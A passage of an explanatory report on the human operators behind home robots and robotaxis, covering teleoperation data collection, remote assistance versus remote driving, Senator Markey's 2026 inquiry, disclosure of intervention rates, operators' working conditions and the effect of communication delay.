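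A model needs to learn from more than good demonstrations, because small errors add up. If a chore takes 100 movements and the model gets each one right 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake, it will finish only 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). Once it has nudged a cup out of place, the recordings contain no example of what to do next, because a skilled operator never made that mistake. The operator can provide the missing examples by taking over when the model starts to go wrong, and engineers then add these corrections to the training data. After retraining, the model should get further before it needs help, and the next corrections will concern rarer mistakes.

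Collecting such data has become a job. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. An industry executive cited in PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* says companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data from specialist firms. Tau gets its data from paying customers. It logs video, depth measurements and every motion command the operator sends.

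There are signs that robots now need less human help per task. Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that Tau's robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. In October 2025 NEO needed a person for everything the Wall Street Journal saw it do, and 1X has since claimed that it can generate its own actions across "countless scenarios". Both claims come from the companies themselves, and neither includes a count. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings in total, a small sample for judging reliability.

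Market Business News reports that humanoids made by Figure, a Californian rival, completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and partly finished chores did not count. A model trained in the same way, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. If an operator had rescued every failed trial, 44 in 100 would have needed help instead of 91. This large improvement supports the idea that data from people makes robots less dependent on them. But Figure ran the test itself, and because the dataset was a general record of human behaviour, the comparison does not show how much recordings of remote control contribute.

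Epoch AI, a research institute, found in its review of robots in 2026 that companies had commercially deployed robots that navigate autonomously, but had not deployed autonomous robots for most household or industrial tasks. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* observes that people can now give robots goals where they once had to control or program them, but that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Dependence on operators is probably falling for simple chores, but measuring how fast would require monthly figures for the operator's minutes per cleaning. Even if a robot vacuums unaided, it saves no labour if the operator has to keep watching in case something goes wrong.

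1X and Tau defend direct control as a stage, for reasons that will no longer apply once the training succeeds, so they see each chore the software takes over as progress. This is in tension with the arguments at the start, because someone who values direct control for restraining the machine should regret every such handover.

### One operator for every robot

The obvious objection to direct control is cost. If each robot needs its own operator, a cleaning still takes an hour of somebody's work, and possibly more, because the robots are slower than people and Tau's staff have to bring them to the door. Each of Tau's humanoids also costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. At $30 a visit, a robot would need nearly 1,700 visits to earn that back, even if none of the money went to wages.

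Tau's founders have two replies. Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports that Alex Koch, the chief executive, expects a cheaper service to attract people who seldom or never hired a cleaner. Weinzierl argues that cleaning has high turnover and a high risk of injury, and that few people want to do it. Weinzierl's reply is better, because an operator does not kneel on tiles or breathe in cleaning products, which is a gain even if the robot saves no labour. Koch's reply assumes that the service will stay cheap, which the arithmetic above makes doubtful unless operators become much less necessary or the data is worth a lot.

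Distance could also lower the wage bill, since Crowe's remote workers could live wherever labour is cheaper. 1X does not do this for now, as its experts work in the United States. The cost objection has much less force in a reactor or an operating theatre, because fusion operators do not use robots to save on wages, and a remote surgeon treating a patient in Angola is not replacing a cheaper local one.

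### A pen, fetched in three ways

Whether people want a robot to have an operator is a different question from whether it needs one. Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, tested what people want in Japan with the Human Support Robot, a wheeled, one-armed machine made by Toyota, the lead author's employer. The 36 participants were 33 engineering students and three university staff. Each sat in a mock home and asked for a pen by text chat. The robot drove to a table with three pens on it, picked up the one they chose and brought it back.

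Participants did this once in each of three modes, in varying order, and knew beforehand which mode to expect. In the remote mode, they chatted only with an operator, who appeared to control the robot. In the autonomous mode, they chatted only with the robot. In the mixed mode, they chatted with both, and the robot openly asked the operator for help with the grasp.

The robot always drove itself, even when the operator pretended to steer, and the operator always marked the pen on a screen, even when participants believed the robot was autonomous. The robot's movements were almost identical in both cases. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to the idea of an operator and to the conversation that comes with one.

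| Average answer | Remote | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for the robot (rank, 1 is best) | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Sense of security (rank, 1 is best) | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.47 |
| Anxious to relaxed (score, 5 is most relaxed) | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4.06 |

Participants liked the autonomous mode most but ranked both modes with a visible operator above it for security. Straight after each trial, however, they reported feeling slightly more relaxed with the autonomous robot than with the remote one. They ranked the modes for security at the end, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that by then some had reconsidered what the operator contributed. An operator may reassure people more when they think about the robot than while they are using it.

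This only partly supports direct control. The mixed mode gave participants almost the same sense of security as the remote mode, and they found the robot friendlier in the mixed mode. They seem to have valued having a person available, which does not require that person to control every movement. The participants were also mostly young engineers, and the robot was carrying a pen. They might have answered differently if it had been carrying a pan of hot soup, or if they had been in their own homes.

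### A stranger's view of the home

The operator who provides this reassurance also sees private things in the home, such as unpaid bills. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes the fear that someone could ransack a home by remote control, and quotes an online commenter who imagines police with a warrant ordering an operator to search a wallet. A robot lets an operator open drawers, while a fixed camera only lets them watch.

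1X responds by giving the owner control over access. The owner schedules and admits the expert and can mark rooms as forbidden. The company also promises to blur people in the picture. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that NEO will not clean a bathroom it may not enter. Tau also keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. It has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak but not listen.

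Crowe accepts that the risk is real and wants companies to say plainly when a person is in control. He also cites Kyle Vogt, the former head of Cruise, who now has a home-robot company. Vogt compares home robots to Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy worries that customers accepted for the sake of price and convenience. This comparison predicts what people will tolerate, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. It also leaves out guests and children, who did not book the robot.

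A better reply is that a human cleaner also sees the letters. That answers the objection to the live picture, without which nobody could control the robot. It does not justify the recording, which a cleaner does not make and which is needed for training but not for direct control. The two companies differ on whether customers can refuse to be recorded. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers in 2026 accept a "social contract" to provide data. The company also says that owners can opt out. Tau's customers cannot. Tau trains its models on unblurred footage and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for its deletion. If the footage has already been used in training by then, Tau says it will not use it again, but it cannot remove what the model has learned.

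## The case for a machine that is safe alone and only takes advice

Tau's cleaning robot stalled in a customer's home because equipment overheated on the operator's side. If a truck on a freeway lost its remote driver in the same way, somebody could die. Most American companies that run driverless vehicles therefore follow the principle that a vehicle must never have to wait for a message to stay safe. Their software does all the driving, including emergency braking, and remote staff only give it information.

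Six of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in early 2026 defended this principle in their replies; the seventh, Tesla, permits some remote driving. Interiano wrote that if a specialist does not respond to an Aurora truck, "the safety of the truck should not be affected". May Mobility said its agents have "zero direct access" to the controls. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, and Nuro, which develops driving software for carmakers and others, gave similar accounts. Motional objected to Markey's phrase "remote assistance operators" because its staff do not operate the vehicle.

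The industry had already written this distinction down. AVSC (2023), a consortium of vehicle companies attached to SAE, published a best practice that defined remote assistance as giving guidance or suggestions "without direct control of the vehicle". BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a similar proposal for United Nations guidance, under which a person may support tactical decisions, such as which lane to use, while the software performs the entire driving task.

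In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against the AVSC best practice, spending several days at one of the company's centres. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD confirmed that the company followed the best practice. This supports Waymo's claim that its agents advise and do not drive. It is weaker evidence that advice is safe enough, because the companies wrote the best practice themselves, and Aurora says it "led the charge" on the definitions.

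### A question about painted lines

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example from the best practice in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines lead traffic onto the shoulder. The vehicle's software detects the lines, but its rules normally forbid driving on the shoulder, so it requests help.

In principle, a trigger can be a simple threshold. If the software estimates a 55% probability that the lines apply to it, it sends a request, and at 99% it drives on. In their letters, the companies also mention triggers such as an unusual road closure or atypical traffic controls at a pickup point. May Mobility's vehicles send a request when their plan may go beyond their pre-approved driving behaviour.

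Motional's cars usually stop, or slow to a very low speed, before anyone helps them. They send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. At Zoox, a short message appears in a small coloured window at the side of the technician's screen, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

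The agent then has to understand the scene quickly. Waymo's agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and they can rewind to see what happened before the request (*Fleet response*, 2024). Having both views helps them spot what the software has missed, such as a cone that appears in the video but not in the three-dimensional picture. Zoox's staff can also see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

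The answer can take several forms:

| Form of answer | Example | Companies that describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Approve the car's plan to follow the lines onto the shoulder | Motional, May Mobility |
| A choice between options | Say which of two lanes the cones close | Waymo |
| A request for a lane | Ask for two lane changes, to pass a blocked pickup area | Motional, Waymo |
| A suggested path | Draw a line on the screen around the construction zone | Zoox, Waymo |

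The agent does more of the planning in each successive row, but even in the last row the software turns the line into steering and braking. Some answers also allow the car to do things it would not do on its own. For example, Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, but an agent can suggest using one to make room for a truck on a narrow street.

Before it acts, the software checks the agent's answer against what its sensors detect at that moment. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's will not carry out a plan if an object is in the path, even if the agent has approved it. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into that path, and backs up to make space only once the road is clear.

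The car has to do the check itself because a remote agent's answer is always out of date by the time it arrives. If the answer took four seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would by then be 20 metres from where the agent first saw them. No agent can reliably allow for that, but the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist's new position.

When no answer comes, or the answer doesn't help, Aurora's trucks pull off the road and Motional's cars remain stopped, according to their letters. May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired. A Waymo car may also stop after receiving advice if its software finds no safe way to follow it. If the car can't set off again later, roadside staff come to drive it away.

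The companies also use these sessions to reduce the need for future ones. Motional uses plans that its agents have reviewed as training data, much as Tau uses its operators' movements. Motional's data is less detailed, since it contains a path rather than a continuous series of steering commands, but its software can already steer.

### Brakes that nobody can reach from outside

In this design, a communication delay does not delay braking, because the remote assistant has no part in it. A remote driver who sees a child late also brakes late. Zoox wrote that even if staff have "stale" information, the car will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo says it has never used remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to delay. Likewise, when a Waymo car detects that it has been in a collision, it alerts an agent to confirm this, but it pulls over with or without the confirmation.

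The companies therefore see a slow answer as only a delay. This holds for a passenger who waits a little longer in a parked car, but less so for other people when the car is waiting in a junction, as many of Waymo's were during the San Francisco power cut.

The second argument is that this design gives attackers less control. Aurora's software does not accept remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so, as Interiano puts it, "neither Aurora's team members nor external actors can remote control a vehicle". A company that uses remote driving has to build a channel from the internet to the brakes and keep everyone else out of it. Someone who stole an operator's login at Aurora could send a truck bad advice but could not steer it directly.

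This is a good argument, but it covers only one route of attack. An intruder could still mislead many vehicles at once with plausible advice, or jam the link and leave them without help. If a company updates its driving software wirelessly, an attacker who can tamper with the updates could control the vehicles without remote steering.

Giving up remote driving also has a disadvantage, because someone at the scene may have to move a stopped car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to do this with a Waymo at the scene of a shooting. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the driving software and drive to a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. A remote driver might have been faster, and would have left the officer free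 to do his job.

### Two miles an hour, and ten

Waymo's 2 mph tool, which had not been used outside training as of February 2026, is meant for a similar emergency. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At 2 mph it covers about nine metres in ten seconds. Waymo calls this prompting, not driving. By Shi and colleagues' test, it would be remote driving if the agent's command goes straight to the controllers, but it is unclear from Waymo's letter whether it does.

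Tesla openly permits remote driving at up to 10 mph as a last resort. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, and its software has to grant access. The software also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

The speed limit reduces the danger, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 10 mph it has only 16% of the energy it has at 25 mph. But the limit does not prevent collisions. UA.News lists five under remote control, including one with a tree stump in Houston and another with a dumpster in an Austin alley, at about 1 mph. In July 2025 an operator in Austin accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. A safety monitor was behind the wheel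 at the time, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla does not say in its letter whether its software should block a command that steers into a fence, but the software evidently did not block this one.

Tesla nevertheless presents its service as less dependent on operators than Waymo's. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla told Californian regulators its operators deal only with rare situations, while Waymo's give guidance more often. Outsiders can't check this because neither company publishes its intervention rate.

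Other exceptions are less dramatic. Motional's agents may direct a car to move or to stop safely at an emergency scene. When the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pressed the help button in a Waymo, the support agent was able to direct the car to pull over. The software still carries out these manoeuvres, but an instruction to stop is stronger than advice.

*Comparing Robotaxis* describes rides that Smith took in early 2025 with Waymo in San Francisco and with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, in Wuhan. When an Apollo Go car needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan centre steers, brakes and accelerates it with controls like those of a car. Smith could not tell for certain when this happened, but he suspected it in several places where the car drove more assertively while its steering wheel moved more gradually. Once, his car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, he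 believes, a remote driver rescued it.

Baidu and Waymo both classify their cars as level 4, and Smith does not think that remote driving by itself makes Baidu's classification wrong. For him, the level depends on what the car does if remote help fails to arrive. An Apollo Go car belongs at level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but level 3 is arguably the better label if it would be left on a dangerous course. He applies the same test to Waymo, whose cars would arguably also be at level 3 if they paused in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not.

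Smith's test separates being safe alone from ruling out remote driving, which the companies' letters treat as one idea. A car could be safe alone and still let a remote driver move it once it has stopped. Making remote driving impossible also doesn't guarantee that a car will stop somewhere safe. The argument that a car must not have to wait for a message to be safe therefore supports good onboard software, but it does not by itself rule out all remote driving. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* reaches a compatible position for a different reason, arguing that developers should choose between the two based on where the vehicle will operate and which situations it will meet there. The case for removing remote access altogether needs the separate argument about attackers, or evidence that remote drivers do more harm than they prevent.

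### What the software has to get right

For the design to work, the software must detect when it needs help, reject bad advice, and always be able to reach a safe state unaided. The best evidence for it is Waymo's safety record. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, and remote agents were available throughout, so it measures the safety of the car with their help, not the car alone.

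Remote assistance can't help a car that never requests it. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent requests are a cost problem, not a safety problem, and that the danger lies in a car that should have called for help but drives on without realising it. Suppose the software fails to detect a difficult situation with probability *m*. When it does detect one, it asks a remote agent, who gives a wrong answer with probability *w*, and the software fails to catch that answer with probability *c*. The chance that the car does the wrong thing is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*wc*. If *m* is 1%, *w* is 2% and *c* is 10% (invented figures), the total is about 1.2%. More than four fifths of that comes from situations the software failed to detect, and better agents cannot reduce that part.

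Events in autumn 2026 cast doubt on this premise. Waymo recalled about 4,500 robotaxis after 11 of them entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after the company changed its cars' operating area to avoid such closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports an earlier recall, in June, of about 3,900 cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended its freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

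The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that the cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, and that Waymo knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. Neither Infobae nor The Straits Times reports whether the cars had requested help. Either the software failed to detect that it needed help, an agent gave a wrong answer and the software accepted it, or the cars requested help and drove on without an answer. Each would be a design failure, but it is harder to judge how serious without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

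The software is also less able to reject bad advice than it may seem. It works well when the advice would lead the vehicle into an obstacle, because a sensor can detect the object whatever the agent believes. But agents mostly answer questions about meaning, such as whether painted lines apply or which lane the cones close. If the software could check those answers reliably, it would seldom need to ask. The vehicle has to check the reply with the same cameras and software that could not resolve the scene, so *c* is probably highest in the situations that lead to requests. All the companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts it, citing a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after an agent's mistake. The industry does not rely on the software alone, and in August 2026 AVSC (2026) published a further best practice on how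 to train and assess remote assistants.

It is also unclear what counts as a safe state. The original example of a "minimal risk condition" was a car stopped on the shoulder or otherwise out of traffic, but Smith considers the concept "rather hopelessly confused" by now. If it includes stopping in a live lane, almost any car can reach it, but passengers on a freeway may then be in great danger. If it requires leaving the lane, a car may need help to get there. Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's remote driving are both meant to move cars that have stopped where they should not be. Markey's office similarly points out that a plan for cars to pull over when they lose contact with remote staff assumes that they can leave the road without guidance.

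The principle is easier to apply to road vehicles than to other robots, because stopping a road vehicle is usually better than letting it carry on. A humanoid that stops halfway across a kitchen with a pan of boiling water is still holding the pan, and a drone that stops its motors falls.

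## The case for disclosing and regulating remote staff

A company that considers its vehicles safe on their own can regard its remote agents as a help desk. Critics reply that anyone who can change what a machine does is part of its safety system, whatever the company calls the job. They also argue that the public cannot judge how independent a machine is if the company does not disclose the role of the people who help it.

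Supporters' best example comes from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that had stopped with its red lights on and its stop signs out. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past, as did three human drivers. The agent never touched the controls, but the wrong answer led the car to break a law that protects children.

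Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case, from January 2024, in which a Waymo ran a red light after a remote agent gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

### Six jobs, each with a duty

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, thinks the quarrel over "drivers" and "assistants" misses the point. He divides the work into six jobs in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. An operator steers, a supervisor watches and steps in unprompted, a decider answers the machine's questions, and a responder deals with crashes and stuck vehicles. Standby staff have to stay sober and alert in case a machine needs them, and maintainers keep the equipment fit to run. People can do each job on site or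 remotely, and carelessness in any of them can get somebody hurt.

Most robotaxi agents are deciders most of the time, and the companies deny that deciders are responsible for safety. Koopman counters that the software requests an answer only when its confidence is too low to act without one, so the answer matters and whoever gives it owes some care. If the answer could not change anything, requesting it would be a waste of time. This argument holds for every answer a car uses, but it does not apply to the many requests that Waymo's cars resolve before an agent replies.

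One reader of Koopman's essay suggested that an agent's advice might relax the ordinary driving rules while the car still follows its own rules against collisions. The companies say they do something similar. This approach would probably not have helped in Austin, because drivers have to wait for a school bus in case a child runs out, and sensors cannot detect the child before the child appears.

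Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote help "for the foreseeable future", because engineers cannot train software on every odd situation and because the same object can require different behaviour in different settings. A stop sign on the side of a bus, for example, does not mean the same thing as one on a pole. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports a warning from Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who is now a robotics professor at George Mason University, that a communication delay or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

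The industry relies on AVSC's best practice, under which remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, replies that deciding whether a light is red is part of driving. The two sides partly mean different things by responsibility. The companies mean that the software makes the final choice, while Koopman means accountability for a bad choice, which a computer cannot bear.

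### Seven companies, fourteen questions

Markey (2026) wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February to ask fourteen questions about their remote staff. He complained that the companies had revealed little about how often an agent has to step in, except where a few states require it. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed under Markey's questioning that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines.

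Markey had compared these agents to aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal certificate although they never touch an aircraft's controls. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, objected that a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while an agent answers one question and returns to the pool. The jobs do differ in this way, but a wrong answer from an agent can still cause harm.

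The report came out on 31 March with five findings:

1. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.
2. Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
3. Only Waymo has a substantial share of agents without an American driving licence.
4. The delay over the link varies between companies, and no federal rule limits it.
5. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin case puts in doubt.

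Waymo's overseas staff worried politicians of both parties, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) names Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, alongside the Democratic senator Edward J. Markey. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, though Waymo says it trains them on local US road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, that foreign law may apply to the data, and that distance adds delay. Waymo answers that the quality of the network matters more than distance. It leaves the hardest work, such as dealing with crashes, to agents in the United States.

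Some of these worries are reasonable, but the Austin case does not support them. Markey's office wondered whether the agent had an American licence. Koopman says the agent was in Michigan, so requiring all agents to work in the United States would have made no difference.

In another of the fourteen questions, Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Only Motional said plainly that it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential, Zoox referred to its public crash reports, and Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, and Nuro said only that it had had no at-fault incidents. The five findings include none of these answers, though they probably matter more for safety than the number of sessions, because a company with very few sessions could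 still have a worse record than one with thousands of harmless sessions a day.

In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, written with Koopman, Yoshida also faults the investigation, but for a different reason. Yoshida thinks Markey did not do enough to highlight the operators' own accountability.

### Reasons for keeping the rate secret

The companies gave several reasons for not publishing an intervention rate. A standard definition would answer some of them.

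| Reason | Companies that give it | Would a standard definition answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rates are not comparable between companies | May Mobility | Yes |
| A request is often harmless, so the total reveals little about safety | Waymo | Mostly, if it separates kinds of request |
| The rate keeps changing as the software improves | May Mobility, Waymo | No, but regular reporting would |
| The figures are commercially sensitive | Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo | No |

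A useful definition would set a standard unit, with separate counts for requests, answers and retrievals, each sorted by subject, so that no company could pick the most flattering number. This should not be expensive, because the companies already log their sessions, and Waymo breaks its requests down by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

The fact that rates keep changing is a weak reason not to publish them. Governments publish unemployment figures because unemployment changes from month to month. A series of dated figures would let outsiders check Waymo's claim that its requests per mile have fallen substantially, although May Mobility is right that past results may not predict future ones.

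Commercial sensitivity is the strongest of the four reasons. Waymo argues that the figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow, and that releasing them would risk national security. Nuro also mentions security. Competitors and the public both want to know how well the software copes alone, so no definition can inform the public without also informing competitors. Reporting in confidence to a regulator would be a compromise. Waymo objects to giving the figures in a letter that might be published because it has no legal protection, and both Tesla and Interiano, for Aurora, offered to discuss more in private. That would help the regulator but not inform passengers. The companies can evidently tolerate some embarrassment, since Waymo and Zoox already let the government publish their crash descriptions in full.

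Cummings suspects a simpler motive. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes her view that disclosure would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". That all seven companies stayed silent is some evidence for this, because a company with an impressive rate would have a reason to advertise it. But without a common definition of what to count, a company that published an honest figure could lose out to a rival that counted less.

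Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, objects to the "gotcha" satisfaction that greeted Peña's testimony and wants remote help to become a normal topic. This is a good reason for companies to publish more. Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* at first described the cars as switching control to remote drivers, and the site later had to correct the article. Without figures, readers can easily believe that the cars are either fully independent or secretly driven from abroad.

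### What has followed

Markey sent his report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, with a letter asking it to investigate. In the letter, he concedes that remote staff "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard (Markey, 2026). NHTSA does not appear to have announced such an investigation. It wrote to developers in July, but about driverless cars that drive into emergency scenes and block ambulances.

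The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also promised a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for delay, and for reporting. On 16 June the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) listed his recent work on vehicle safety, which did not include that bill but did include an older proposal, the AV Safety Data Act. The Act, announced in January (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Outsiders would then have the mileage they need to calculate interventions per mile, but they would still lack the number of interventions.

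California has gone further. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September. The law, most of which takes effect in July 2028, expands reporting and sets rules on where remote drivers work and what licence they hold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the bill's March version, lists remote assistants as well as drivers. If the final rules on location and licences cover only drivers, they will exclude most of the people Markey asked about, because six of the seven companies say they have no remote drivers.

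### Demonstrations with a hidden operator

Robot makers face a similar complaint. Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids at the "We, Robot" event in October 2024, where, according to Sims, the robots' replies acknowledged that people were helping. Sims also mentions a widely shared video in which an Optimus copies its operator taking off a headset and then falls over. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article on the hidden human work behind humanoids.

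A remotely controlled demonstration is good evidence about a robot's body, including its motors and hands, but not that its software can choose the right movements. A viewer who does not know about the operator will credit the software with choosing them.

Suppose an investor thinks a robot's software is as likely as not to be able to fold shirts. Capable software succeeds in 90% of demonstrations and incapable software in 10%. One success without an operator should raise the investor's confidence from 50% to 90%. With a skilled operator, the robot might succeed 90% of the time whatever the software can do, so a success should leave the investor's confidence at 50%. An investor who does not know about the operator will still raise their confidence to 90%.

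Mistaking an operator's abilities for the robot's own can be expensive. If an operator earns $20 an hour (an assumed wage) and attends to one robot for 2,000 hours a year, the robot costs $40,000 a year in wages, twice the purchase price of a NEO. A buyer may learn only after delivery that the robot needs a remote operator, a stranger, to look around the kitchen. A regulator may approve software based on a test that an operator passed, and the company may later assign ten robots to each operator.

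A true statement can mislead in the same way. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Tesla's robotaxis were driving with "no safety monitor in the car". Futurism, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla appeared to have people watching from a second car following behind.

A caption would prevent most of this, as long as it states what the operator did. "Human-assisted" could mean that the operator answered one question or controlled every finger. The caption should also give the number of failed attempts, since editing makes even an independent robot look better. NEO's ear lights give people in the home some of this information, but they don't help someone who watches an advertisement and doesn't know what the colours mean.

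### Night shifts and handling times

Remote work of this kind is older than robotaxis. Sims points out that workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders at Presto Automation's supposedly autonomous drive-throughs, and that workers in India monitored customers in Amazon's shops without checkouts. The letters to Markey describe the working conditions of robotaxi and truck agents in some detail:

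| Company | Where agents work | Typical shift | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | 9 hours, some overnight | Agents can log out for a break, and the system reassigns their tasks |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | No retaliation against staff who report fatigue |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7¾ hours | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
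| Tesla | Texas, California | 7½ hours at the desk | At most five days in a row |

These are the employers' accounts, and none of the letters includes a wage. Aurora's agents are employees who can receive bonuses and shares, while Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through outside vendors. Tesla does not require operators to keep working if they report fatigue, but it warns that they may be fired for drowsy driving, which could make tired operators less willing to report it. May Mobility takes tired agents off duty without disciplining them, which seems the safer policy.

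Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. In his essay on remote assistants, Koopman imagines that such a system could lead to an untrained, sleepless teenager abroad tapping "proceed" while a call-centre timer runs, and a robotaxi killing a pedestrian. Waymo's agents, by contrast, need licences and clean driving records, and 45% of them take a random drug and alcohol test every three months. But Koopman predicts that competition will push companies towards the cheapest staff the law allows, and perhaps towards chatbots. This is plausible where no law sets minimum standards for these staff.

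A revised bill of 9 November would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours, set a ratio of operators to vehicles and require operators to hold a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). The bill would also give some workers the right to bargain collectively. Among these workers, Rogers lists ride-hailing drivers and the contractors who maintain the cars, but not the remote operators.

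## Whether a distant person can see and decide in time

A remote operator sees what happened a moment ago, and the operator's command reaches the robot a moment later. Limits on shifts and licensing rules may produce better operators, but they can't shorten these delays. The delays matter more the faster things change around the robot.

### Tasks that can wait

In experiments at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people handling objects under delay move and then wait, which keeps them accurate but slows them down. If a job takes *T* seconds without delay and the operator pauses *n* times, it takes about *T* + *nd* seconds with a round-trip delay of *d* seconds. A 20-second job with eight pauses would take about 24 seconds with a half-second delay and 41 seconds with the 2.6-second delay of a link to the Moon.

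A remote operator can pause to wait for a delayed picture as long as nothing important happens in the meantime. This works for the operator of a home humanoid handling a towel, because the towel stays where it is. A surgeon can hold the instruments still, but a cut vessel keeps bleeding. Driving is even harder, because the car is moving and the remote driver can only wait by stopping it.

A remote driver who keeps the car moving has to steer using delayed video. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph points two degrees away from the direction of its lane. If a driver on board takes one second to react, the car drifts 47 centimetres in that time. With a remote driver who reacts as quickly but has a half-second round-trip delay, it drifts 70 centimetres, and most lanes leave less than a metre on either side of the car.

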